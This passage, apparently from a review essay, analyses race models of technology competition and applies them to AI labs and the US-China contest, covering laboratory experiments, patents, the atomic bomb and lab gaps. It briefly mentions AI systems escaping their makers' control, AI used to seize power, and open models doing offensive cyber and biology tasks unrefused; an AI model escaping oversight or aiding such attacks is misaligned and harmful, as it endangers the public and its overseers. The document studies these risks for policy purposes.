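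Finally, a leader's restraint achieves less if the laggard can cause the disaster by itself. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers, the danger depends only on the frontier, so a leader that stops knows it is safe from its rival's work until the rival passes it. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard can deploy a dangerous version of the technology while still behind, and a pause by the leader would not prevent this.

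An appendix to *Racing to Ruin* examines the case where the danger also depends on how many firms are still developing. In that case, the ceiling depends on the danger one firm creates alone. If each of the two firms in the profit-share example contributed half the danger, a firm whose rival had stopped would face a disaster rate of 0.01t. The ceiling would rise from 10 to 20, because continuing is safer for one firm once the other has stopped.

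### Verification and additional rivals

One objection is that laboratories and governments cannot reliably see whether a rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh accept that this can determine whether rivals stop, but they think firms can change it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they suggest that firms commit to revealing internal progress before deployment, for example by admitting an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. This would shorten the time a firm could cheat before its rival found out. It would do less to reduce distrust, since an evaluator can report what a firm is doing today but not whether it would stop if its rival did.

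Roussel and colleagues reply only that a moratorium can be in a state's interest, and acknowledge that states could still fail to reach an agreement if they have no way to verify it. States may also sabotage each other. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome in a single round, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Conditions for cooperation could emerge in the model only when Root adds cumulative dangers such as misuse and loss of control.

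Another objection is that real races often have more than two competitors. Fudenberg and Koh answer that the reasoning behind the ceiling works for any number of firms. The last firm still developing would stop at the ceiling, so if two were left and one stopped, the other would too, and the same reasoning extends to the full group. But having more firms can raise the ceiling. When n level firms share the profit in the earlier example, a firm's profit grows at κ(1 − 1/n), which increases with n because the firm has more rivals to take profit from. The ceiling rises from 10 with two firms to 13.3 with three and 16 with five, and the chance of a disaster by that point rises from 63 percent to 83 percent and 92 percent.

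More rivals also make trust harder. If a firm in a race of five is 90 percent sure that each rival will stop, and the rivals decide independently, it is only 66 percent sure that all four will. Roussel and colleagues expect additional states to shrink the range of conditions in which a moratorium is rational, though they model only two states. They also assume that the race ends with the first superintelligence, but a losing state might still build its own and create a new danger.

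Another weakness of *Racing to Ruin* is that it treats stops as permanent, although a company that halts a project can usually restart it. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that the ceiling no longer applies if firms can resume. A threat to resume could keep a race going beyond that ceiling, but it could also support an earlier stop, because each firm would know that breaking the truce would restart the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, this kind of threat sustains pacing if both firms prefer pacing to a joint race, they see each other's progress without delay, and the disaster rate is no higher than the upper boundary.

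## What laggards do in experiments and in real races

Whether a leader can slow down and still expect to win depends on what the laggard does. The models predict that the laggard will quit or ease off, gamble on high-variance research before it quits, or cut safety once an attempt is worth the risk. Researchers have tested parts of each prediction in laboratory experiments and against sports results and patent records, but hardly any of these tests let the laggard choose among all three.

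### Effort from behind

Zizzo (2002) had 36 participants play Harris and Vickers's multi-stage race. The theory predicts that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder as the gap narrows. In the experiment, however, leaders invested no more than followers who were moderately far behind, and the leader did not end up investing almost alone as the gap widened. Level players invested more near the finish, but investment rose with progress in general, which the theory does not explain. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between leaders and followers.

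*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) reports a larger test of a race without luck. Its 94 participants each played ten races to 16 points for a prize of 20. In every round, a player chose zero, one or two points of effort, at a cost of 0, 0.2 or 0.8. If both players worked, each also gained a point from the other's research. The design and its equilibrium resemble those of the third model of Fudenberg and colleagues. In equilibrium, players who are level both work at full effort, while a player two or more points behind quits and lets the leader finish at low effort.

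| Points behind | No effort | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 18% | 61% |
| 3 | 33% | 21% | 47% |
| 4 | 53% | 16% | 31% |

Laggards gave up, but later than they should have. At five or more points behind, they made no effort in about 94 percent of rounds. Leaders were also slow to relax, choosing high effort 73 percent of the time when two points ahead.

Laggards rarely gained by persisting, since players who started ahead won about 95 percent of their races. In the longer races, it would have cost a player two points behind 4, a fifth of the prize, to match a hard-working leader. Behaviour moved towards the equilibrium in the second half of each session, so some of the persistence was probably due to inexperience.

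In Kassab and Xie's race, average effort was about 1.7 for level players, 1.5 for leaders and 0.9 for followers. Zizzo did not find this ranking. The results may differ because a follower in Zizzo's race could always hope to catch up through good luck, whereas one in Kassab and Xie's could catch up only if the leader reduced their effort.

Kassab and Xie also describe two experiments. In one, by Aghion and colleagues (2018), stiffer competition in the product market made level firms invest more in research and laggards invest less, as the discouragement argument suggests. In the other, Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010) studied races without an end. Participants responded less to costs and prizes than a Markov perfect equilibrium implies, and a version of the theory that allows for random mistakes fitted their behaviour better. Real laggards may therefore become gradually more likely to give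 up, rather than quitting at a sharp exit point like those the models calculate.

### Gambling in laboratory contests

None of these participants could choose a riskier line of research. Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, gave two players a choice between a safe and a risky strategy, sometimes with one player ahead. In their theory, the best choice depends on the size of the lead and whether the two players' risky strategies succeed or fail together. If they do, a leader can keep its lead by copying the laggard's gamble, as in Cabral's model of research paths. The participants mostly behaved as the theory predicted.

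That result supports the gambling view, but people also gamble in contests when they have no reason to. In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) gave 192 students 100 tokens each in every round, so nobody started behind. A student could bet any number of them on a lottery with a one-in-five chance of success, and whoever had the most tokens in the group won a cash prize.

The best bet was zero. In a group of four, a student who bet less than the other three would win whenever all their bets failed, which had a 51 percent chance of happening. Relying on one's own bet offered a 20 percent chance at most. Even so, students bet heavily:

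| Group size | Payout on a successful bet | Students learned the winner's total | Average bet | Bets of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 times the stake | Yes | 52.1 | 18% |
| 4 | 4 times the stake | Yes | 50.5 | 20% |
| 4 | 4 times the stake | No | 36.7 | 28% |
| 2 | 4 times the stake | No | 17.8 | 63% |

Players bet more when they had more rivals and when they were told the winner's total. The higher the winner's total in one round, the more the others bet in the next. They seem to have copied the lucky winner, even though the winner's gamble had been a mistake. The fact that laggards gamble is therefore weak evidence that they do so for the reasons in the models. A good test has to compare laggards with leaders or level players in the same contest.

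*Risk Taking in Winner-Take-All Competition* (Kräkel, Nieken and Przemeck, 2008) reports an experiment in which pairs of players competed, with one player, the favourite, having lower effort costs than the other, the underdog. The favourite first chose high or low risk for the whole contest, and then both players chose their effort. When the choice of risk would not affect either player's effort, theory predicts that the favourite will choose low risk to protect its advantage, and the participants clearly followed this prediction.

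The theory also implies that the favourite should choose high risk when this makes effort pointless for both players, saving them its cost, or when it discourages only the underdog. The evidence for these two cases was weaker, especially for the second, which resembles the preemptive motive in Liu's model. In theory the underdog never does worse with high risk, but the experiment did not let underdogs choose their level of risk.

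### Gambling in sport and on television

Weightlifters must announce the weight they will attempt, so researchers can measure the risk they take separately from how well they perform. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, found that athletes ranked just behind the leaders take the most risk. An earlier version, *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments*, found that risk-taking increases from first place to sixth, and that athletes ranked lower make safer attempts. Athletes were also over 30 percent less likely to lift the announced weight when ranked first than when ranked tenth, and pressure seems to be the reason.

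This is close to what Liu's model predicts, which is that laggards take more risk when the gap is moderate and give up when it is wide. But the athletes at the bottom made safer attempts instead of dropping out. Safer attempts would be pointless in a winner-take-all race, but they make sense in a competition with three medals and a published ranking, because a modest successful lift still earns a better place than a failed one. *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* (2024) reports that pressure from rivals also raises the weights attempted in bench-press competitions, although the response varies greatly between lifters.

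*The Liability of Leading*, a study of bets in the Tournament of Champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, found instead that leaders tend to take excessive risks to stay in the lead, while followers' attention shifts between winning and surviving. In this tournament, the winners of the first-round games advance, and so do the highest-scoring losers. HuffPost (2011) reported that a score of $9,300 almost guaranteed a place in the next round, yet 43 percent of leaders with at least that much still bet, which could only reduce their chances of advancing.

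These leaders may have cared about winning the game itself, which the models leave out. They may also have miscalculated. *Aspiration and Survival in Jeopardy!* (Shapira and Zur, 2003) found that very few players in the tournament chose the best strategic bet, even though they were among the show's most experienced contestants.

Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach (2017), in *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments*, tested whether professional teams gamble when they are behind after the first of two stages, and whether an early lead makes the leader try harder. Their data supported neither prediction. The evidence for gambling from behind is therefore mixed. It is strongest where the laggard is close, can see the gap and has an obvious way to take more risk.

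### Cutting safety from behind

The sports and lottery studies involve high-variance choices but no risk of disaster. The most direct evidence on haste comes from an experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which pairs of online participants played as rival technology companies. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, for an average of nine rounds. The player who had advanced further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

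Unsafe development was faster than safe development and paid 1.4 units more per round whatever the opponent did. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds the player had spent on unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Two players who were always safe could each expect 59 units. Two who were always unsafe could each expect about 61 if the maximum risk was 10 percent, 27 if it was 60 percent and 7 if it was 90 percent. A participant who responded to these incentives should have been much more careful at 90 percent than at 60.

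Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered that prediction, recording it before they collected the data, but the results did not support it. From the second round on, participants in both groups chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. The researchers had also preregistered that people's general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice between gambles, would predict unsafe play, and it did not. They later added the 10 percent group, which chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time. This difference was statistically significant in a direct comparison, so participants did not ignore the danger entirely.

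The title's finding that falling behind drives unsafe development comes from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they had not committed to testing. The regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In the simplest regression that includes race position, being ahead is associated with slightly more unsafe play, the opposite of the title's claim. The coefficient is +0.106 per step of lead, or +0.065 after controlling for the participant's first choice, and neither is significant at the 5 percent level.

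The negative coefficients appear only when the effect of position can vary with what both players did in the previous round. The first row below comes directly from the paper, and the other rows are sums of its coefficients. A negative number means that participants who were behind played less safely.

| Previous round | Effect of a one-step lead | Same, accounting for the first choice |
|---|---|---|
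| Both safe | −0.238 | −0.296 |
| Participant safe, opponent unsafe | −0.037 | −0.078 |
| Participant unsafe, opponent safe | +0.210 | +0.170 |
| Both unsafe | +0.249 | +0.205 |

Only the −0.296 estimate supports the title at the 5 percent level, and barely (p = 0.048; the −0.238 estimate has p = 0.113). It means that after a round in which both participants were safe, one who was a step behind had about 34 percent higher odds of switching to unsafe development than one who was level. Among participants who had just been unsafe, leaders were more likely to stay unsafe. The pattern is consistent with laggards abandoning caution, but it doesn't show that falling behind generally makes people reckless.

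A player's position in these races also depended partly on earlier choices. Since unsafe players move faster, people who prefer unsafe play tend to end up ahead, which could hide a real effect of falling behind. The payoffs create a bias in the other direction, because a player who was certain to lose could not suffer a setback. Unsafe development therefore earned that player extra money at no risk, whether or not they wanted to catch up.

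Participants responded more clearly to what their opponent did. They were more likely to choose unsafe development if the opponent had just done so, with coefficients between 0.607 and 0.863 in the main regressions. The larger coefficient means the odds more than doubled. The link is weaker in the preregistered type of regression, which allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play, possibly because some pairs were more reckless than others from the start. In that regression, the coefficient for the opponent's last choice is 0.282 (p = 0.057), and the coefficient for being ahead is −0.286 (p = 0.064).

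### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI language models play the same game and compared them with the human participants. They re-ran the human regression and got almost identical coefficients. In a separate analysis of how well each variable predicts the next human choice, the opponent's last action had 48 percent of the weight and the gap had 14 percent.

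The models differed far more from one another than the human risk groups did. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54 percent of the time, close to the human average of 56 percent, and three Google Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

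Pham and colleagues tested how position affected how often two models were unsafe in races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20 percent of the time when it led and 33 percent when it was last, which looks like the fear of falling behind. When the instructions described the company's executive as a keen risk-taker, it was unsafe 63 percent of the time when it led and 50 percent when it was last. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal is a selection effect, in which the copies that took more risks got ahead. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about 85 percent of the time in every position, unless the instructions gave the executive a different attitude to risk.

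It is also unclear how well language models follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not part of the comparison with humans. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. A model that loses track of the gap cannot respond to it sensibly. For now, these results show that an AI agent's behaviour in a race depends heavily on the model and its instructions, and give little support to any general rule about laggards.

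### Patent races

Real patent races involve larger stakes, but outsiders seldom see who was behind or when a firm gave up. In an early study of the disk drive industry, Lerner (1997) found that firms trailing the leader were the most likely to innovate. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, describe the study as support for Reinganum's theory of patent races. The finding is evidence that laggards do not give up quickly. However, disk drive makers compete over successive product generations and earn money along the way. A leader may innovate less because a new product would replace its own sales, a motive that does not exist in a race for a single prize.

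Thompson and Kuhn identified races across the whole American patent system. The patent office keeps an application secret for about 18 months, so a second firm can apply for the same invention without knowing that it has lost. The examiner then rejects the second firm's overlapping claims and cites the earlier application. Thompson and Kuhn searched for such rejections where the two applications were filed at nearly the same time, and estimated that 10 to 11 percent of patents were part of a race.

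Many laggards therefore carry on to the end, which contradicts the models in which a tiny lead always ends the race. But the method cannot detect a race that a laggard left early, so it does not show what share of laggards quit. Many of the laggards it does detect continued without knowing that they were behind, whereas the models of discouragement assume that laggards know this.

Losing a patent race is also less damaging than the models assume. The founder of GoPro, for example, filed a patent application with 47 claims for a wrist-worn camera harness. The examiner rejected 27 of them because a 1982 patent already covered the idea, but the final patent still contained 17. This was not a race, since the inventions were decades apart, but the same rule applies in races. Winners of patent races are only 11 percent more likely than losers to do related research afterwards. A firm that can keep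 part of its invention and use what it learned has a reason to continue even when it expects to come second.

### The atomic bomb

The American atomic bomb project is the best-known case of a competitor that worked intensely because it believed it might be behind. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in late 1938, and in 1939 physicists who had fled to America warned the US government that Germany might build a bomb. For several years, many of the scientists involved assumed that Germany had a head start.

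In 1942 nobody knew which method of producing bomb material would work best, so the Americans pursued several at once rather than giving up or betting everything on one long shot. They also began building huge plants before they had fully tested the processes. This was wasteful, but it made an early success more likely. The laggard in Liu's model has to choose between a safe line and a risky one, whereas a rich enough state can pay for many risky lines at once.

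Some dangers also remained unacceptable despite the fear of Germany. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, and his colleagues calculated that it would not. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later recalled that they would have had to abandon the bomb if they could not firmly rule this out, because even Nazi rule was better than the end of humanity. Compton's enmity toward Germany was therefore below 1.

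The belief about Germany was wrong. In 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the programme remained a modest effort to build a reactor. In November 1944 Allied investigators found documents in Strasbourg that showed this. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project soon afterwards, but work went on at full speed. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August.

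So the race continued even after the news that the rival had all but dropped out. This does not refute the models in which a leader relaxes, since by then the project had other purposes, including the war against Japan and American power after it. But it does suggest that a project begun out of fear can continue after the fear has gone. Germany's behaviour is no clearer as evidence on whether laggards get discouraged. Its army scaled back because the goal seemed too distant, not because it saw an American lead. German physicists held in England were astonished by the news of Hiroshima because they had thought they were ahead. Both sides had misjudged the gap, so neither was responding to its true size.

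### An experiment that could separate the views

Some of these findings probably apply beyond the laboratory. People persist from behind for longer than the models predict, copy a rival's recklessness, and respond to the gap they perceive. The rates of quitting or unsafe play do not transfer, because participants played for a few pounds or dollars and could not lose their own money, and any disasters hurt only the player who had taken the risk. A government that fears for its survival might behave quite differently. The most useful improvement to these experiments would be to let the same laggard quit, gamble or cut safety.

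The staged race described earlier could serve as a starting point, with the leader one discovery from the finish, the laggard k discoveries away, and a running cost of c for each. Now add a long shot that completes the laggard's whole project at once, at rate 1/k. Working alone, the laggard would need k units of time on average by either route, but the long shot has a much wider spread. It beats the leader with probability 1/(k + 1), and the laggard's expected profit from it is (V − kc)/(k + 1). For a prize of 10c, the two routes compare as follows:

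| Discoveries the laggard needs | Chance of winning step by step | Chance with the long shot | Expected profit step by step | Expected profit with the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 1.75c | 2.67c |
| 4 | 6% | 20% | −0.31c | 1.20c |
| 8 | 0.4% | 11% | −0.96c | 0.22c |
| 11 | 0.05% | 8% | −0.99c | −0.08c |

Laggards who need four to nine discoveries should quit if they can only work step by step, but should gamble if the long shot is available. If they quit in both cases, discouragement is stronger than the gambling models imply. If they continue in both, neither theory describes them well.

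A third option would double a player's speed but add a chance of disaster. The experimenter should assign the gap at random, so that leaders are not simply the people who like risk. The payoff for losing safely would set the level of enmity. A disaster would wipe out both players' earnings in some groups and only the hasty player's in others. If close races are the most dangerous, haste should be most common between level players, at least in groups where the better performance reliably wins. Haste should instead peak at a moderate gap, where the laggard still has a real chance, if capable laggards are more dangerous and enmity is high.

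In some groups, players should also be able to see when a rival slows down, and to respond. Fudenberg and Koh's theory implies that a shared disaster should produce more restraint in those groups than in groups whose players cannot see this. Tan's theory implies that a larger shared loss should have no effect where players expect no restraint from each other.

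## How well the race for advanced AI fits the models

Companies in the race for advanced AI release new models every few months, and outside testers score them. The results are relevant to the assumptions on which the theories differ, although nobody can randomly assign disasters or gaps between competitors, as in an experiment. Companies are racing each other, and so are the United States and China, and an assumption that suits one of these races may not suit the other.

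### Whether there is a threshold prize

The belief that the first actor to build AGI wins everything rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as a lead big enough to dominate the world. AGI could do the work of huge numbers of scientists and engineers, so its owner might pull ahead economically and then militarily. If AI also speeds up AI research, a short lead could quickly become vast.

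Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any such threshold exists. The argument for racing depends on there being some level of AI at which an actor can dominate a rival just one level behind. But dominance may require a much larger lead, such as level 30 against level 15, which would be hard to build. A laggard can train on the leader's outputs or steal its model. Most observers put AI companies at two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the top level would stop a determined major state. A state that expects to lose can also sabotage or bomb data centres. And if AI improved itself very fast, its makers might lose control of it, and then no state would have the advantage.

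Nuclear weapons are another reason to doubt that the race fits the models. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state safely disarm a nuclear rival. Nobody could test such an attack in advance, and the defender could respond with decoys, random movements and other ways of delivering its weapons.

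Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express their case as a table of payoffs. Two actors get 3 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. An actor that holds back alone gets 0. An actor that races alone would get 4 if a decisive advantage were likely, but they lower this to 3 and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. On these numbers, however, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Restraint pays only if it influences the rival, which they also argue. If racing would certainly make the rival race too, it is worth 1, so holding back is better when it has more than a one-in-three chance of being returned. (They intend the numbers only as a ranking, so the one-in-three figure is an illustration.)

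For companies, the prize already seems to shrink gradually with delay rather than go entirely to the winner. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on one index in September, at 60 percent of the price. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's annual revenue of more than $65 billion. A company that arrives a few months late can therefore still make sales, so every result that depends on the loser getting nothing applies less well to this race.

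The question is open for states, and their behaviour depends on what they believe about the prize. Two governments that both expect the prize to be a decisive advantage will act as the threshold models predict, even if Fearon is right. That belief would gain support if a company whose AI does most of its research kept extending its lead with each release.

### How wide the gaps are

The leading American companies are almost level. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on its capabilities index, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is about four months of progress. But within about a week of Fable's release, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with it. In an October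 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166, three points below the top score at the time.

Most of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China, so their lag behind closed models gives a rough measure of the gap between China and the United States. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a closed model first reached each open model's score. The lag varies with the test. *How far behind are open models?* finds a larger gap on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, than on public ones. Barry compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

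| Open-weight models compared with the closed frontier | Lag |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese), on its release in November 2026 | 64 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, on December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo (American), on December 3, 2026 | 177 days |
| GLM-5.3 (Chinese), cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Open models on public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Open models on private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

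These figures count against the strict version of the discouragement argument, in which a tiny lead ends the race. The laggards have kept competing, and the lead shifts among the American companies, so the close-race view fits those companies best. China's developers are closer to the position that worried Stafford and colleagues, since they are behind but able to build something powerful.

The lag also shows no clear trend. In Raschka's data, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. One possible reason is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that three American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered this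 the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

A small example shows why the answer matters. Measure the gap g in years of frontier progress. Suppose the laggard's own research moves at a fraction s of the leader's speed, and that learning from the leader adds βg, because there is more to learn when the gap is wide. The gap then settles where s + βg = 1, or

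g = (1 − s)/β

With s at 0.7 and β at 1, the laggard stays 3.6 months behind indefinitely. If the leader could prevent the laggard from learning anything from it, the gap would instead grow by 3.6 months every year. But if Chinese developers owe their progress mainly to their own work, s is already close to 1 and blocking distillation would change little. The change in the lag over the year after an effective block would therefore show how much their progress depends on distillation.

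### How uncertain the arrival times are

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in June 2026 that its median expert expected AI to beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, assuming this happens this century. Miles Brundage, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027.

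Even the length of the last stage of the race is hard to predict. Gan cites forecasts of the time between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The forecasters' medians range from 9 to 18 months, but their 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

Recent measurements suggest that AI progress has sped up. On November 5, 2026, METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR also calculated from OpenAI's published figures that pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Faster progress makes a lead of a given length more valuable, because models now improve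 more in three months than they used to.

The winner of a race can be predictable even when the finish date is very uncertain. If rivals use similar methods and the goal turns out to be ten years further away than expected, all of them are delayed. Only luck that affects rivals differently can change the order in which they finish. Suppose one of two companies is three months ahead, and each company's arrival date varies independently, following a bell curve. The leader wins 86 percent of the time if the standard deviation is two months, and 57 percent of the time if it is 12 months. Adding decades of uncertainty that affects both companies equally would not change either figure.

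The acceleration at both Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that rivals share much of the uncertainty. If so, decisiveness is higher than the spread of forecasts implies, which supports the close-race view over the more reassuring results for races governed by luck. But the rapid changes at the top of the index show that luck or release timing still matters over a few months. Researchers could separate luck from release timing by recording how long each leading company takes to match every new record. If the delays were always similar, luck would have little effect. The memoryless models fit badly either way, because AI companies build on their earlier work.

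### What rivals can see of each other

Published scores show where a company was when it prepared its latest release. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Companies also withhold some abilities from the public. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and only approved organisations can use Mythos.

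Outside assessors now have more access to leading AI companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, under which it can remove confidential information and ask for delays in publication. METR therefore works inside both companies at the top of Epoch's index.

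This arrangement gives rivals only a limited way to watch each other. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Rivals learned that Anthropic was accelerating but not how. News like that could support a joint slowdown, or it could lead a company to believe it is falling behind and needs to hurry, as in Ding's model of safety warnings.

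The United States and China have nothing comparable. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's economic and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military AI to be recognisable, for example by its hardware or watermarks. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed on a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The channel could help them explain an accident but would not let either check whether the other had stopped a project.

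Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states cannot tell what their rivals have, and that a faster, more open race could be safer. Brundage replies that speed itself is the problem, because rivals cut corners to keep up. The models support each view under different conditions. Openness helps when luck often decides the race or when rivals can respond to each other's restraint by holding back too, but it does harm when two highly decisive rivals learn that they are evenly matched in the race.

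Misjudging a rival's intentions may matter as much as misjudging its progress. Rendall and colleagues argue that China is not clearly racing to superintelligence and that Americans have done most to spread the idea that it is. They also point out that the US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which it would be unlikely to do if it were determined to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum made a similar case in 2025, citing low government investment, the movement of talent between countries and the number of open frontier models. The last point has weakened, because Mozilla found in September 2026 that the four highest-scoring models were all closed. If the broader argument is right, an American sprint could start a race that is not yet happening.

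The conditions for rivals to match each other's restraint are partly in place among American companies but mostly missing between the two countries, so Tan's pessimism is more plausible there. For a firmer answer, one company could halt a specified kind of training for a few weeks without telling its assessors when. The time they took to notice would measure the detection delay that Fudenberg and Koh's results depend on.

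### Who bears a disaster and who can cause one

Fudenberg and Koh assume that danger depends only on the frontier, whereas Stafford and colleagues allow a laggard to cause a disaster. For deliberate misuse, the evidence supports Stafford and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute, which has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023, estimates that the leading open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025 (The Decoder, *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*). These open models can already do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received them, for about $1,000 each.

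The leader's precautions cannot keep dangerous abilities out of open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which an earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive cyber or risky biology tasks it received. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them. If the leader keeps a dangerous ability behind safeguards and open models reach it six months later, the safeguards have given the world six months to prepare.

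Loss of control over AI fits the frontier assumption better, because a system presumably has to be very capable before it can escape its makers. But a leader that stops at a dangerous level removes the danger only if the laggard stops too. Otherwise the laggard reaches that level later, perhaps with less care. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. When any one of many actors can cause a disaster, the outcome for everyone may depend on the least cautious one.

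Some dangers do not depend on a technical accident. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include preventive war, the use of well-controlled AGI to seize power, and a gradual handover of decisions to machines because each institution fears falling behind. Several of these could happen after someone has won, but most of the models assume the danger ends when the race does.

Real disasters also do not all fit the categories of private and shared. When criminals use an open model to attack hospitals, most of the harm falls on people outside the race. In the worked example on cutting safety, an actor cuts safety only if the gain from speed outweighs its own loss from a disaster. If outsiders bear all the harm, the actor loses nothing, and even slight enmity is enough to make it cut safety. If investigators of serious AI incidents recorded which model was involved and how long its abilities had existed,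 researchers could estimate how much of the danger comes from models behind the frontier.

### What pushes companies to race

Gan offers the most detailed attempt to put numbers on the race between companies. If lab n finishes in month Tₙ, its chance of winning the commercial prize is

pₙ = exp(−κTₙ) / [exp(−κT₁) + … + exp(−κT_N)]

where N is the number of labs and κ is the decisiveness of the contest per month. Only differences between finishing dates matter. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a lead of one year multiplies a lab's odds against each rival by exp(0.9), or about 2.5. Against two level rivals, its chance of the prize is 2.46/(2.46 + 2), or 55 percent, compared with one third if all three are level.

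Present leads are much shorter. Fable 5.2 was four months ahead of the previous record, and on the same formula a lead of that size would raise a lab's chance only from 33 to 40 percent. Gan set κ to the value at which three labs would choose to spend half of their computing power on research, given an assumed prize, rather than estimating it from market data. The 55 percent therefore follows from how fast Gan assumes labs race, and κ would be lower in a market where customers switch easily.

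In the model, labs race because they want to win the prize and because each counts only part of the danger it adds. Gan calculates how much of the extra risk from racing rather than following a common rule comes from the contest for the prize. The share depends on which motive Gan removes first.

| Share of the extra risk that the contest explains | Risk of 75% at full speed | Risk of 25% at full speed |
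|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

The order matters because the two motives multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives every benefit of speed, including the prize, three times as much relative weight. Labs would use 0.33 percent of their computing power for research without the contest, and 3.1 percent if they counted all the danger they add. With both motives, they use 50 percent.

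Which remedy should come first therefore depends on how dangerous AI is. Sharing the prize addresses the larger cause if the risk is 75 percent, but at 25 percent liability does, on average. Gan notes that surveyed AI researchers give median estimates of only 5 to 10 percent. The calculation cannot be applied to estimates that low, because below about 12 percent no value of κ makes labs choose the assumed speed.

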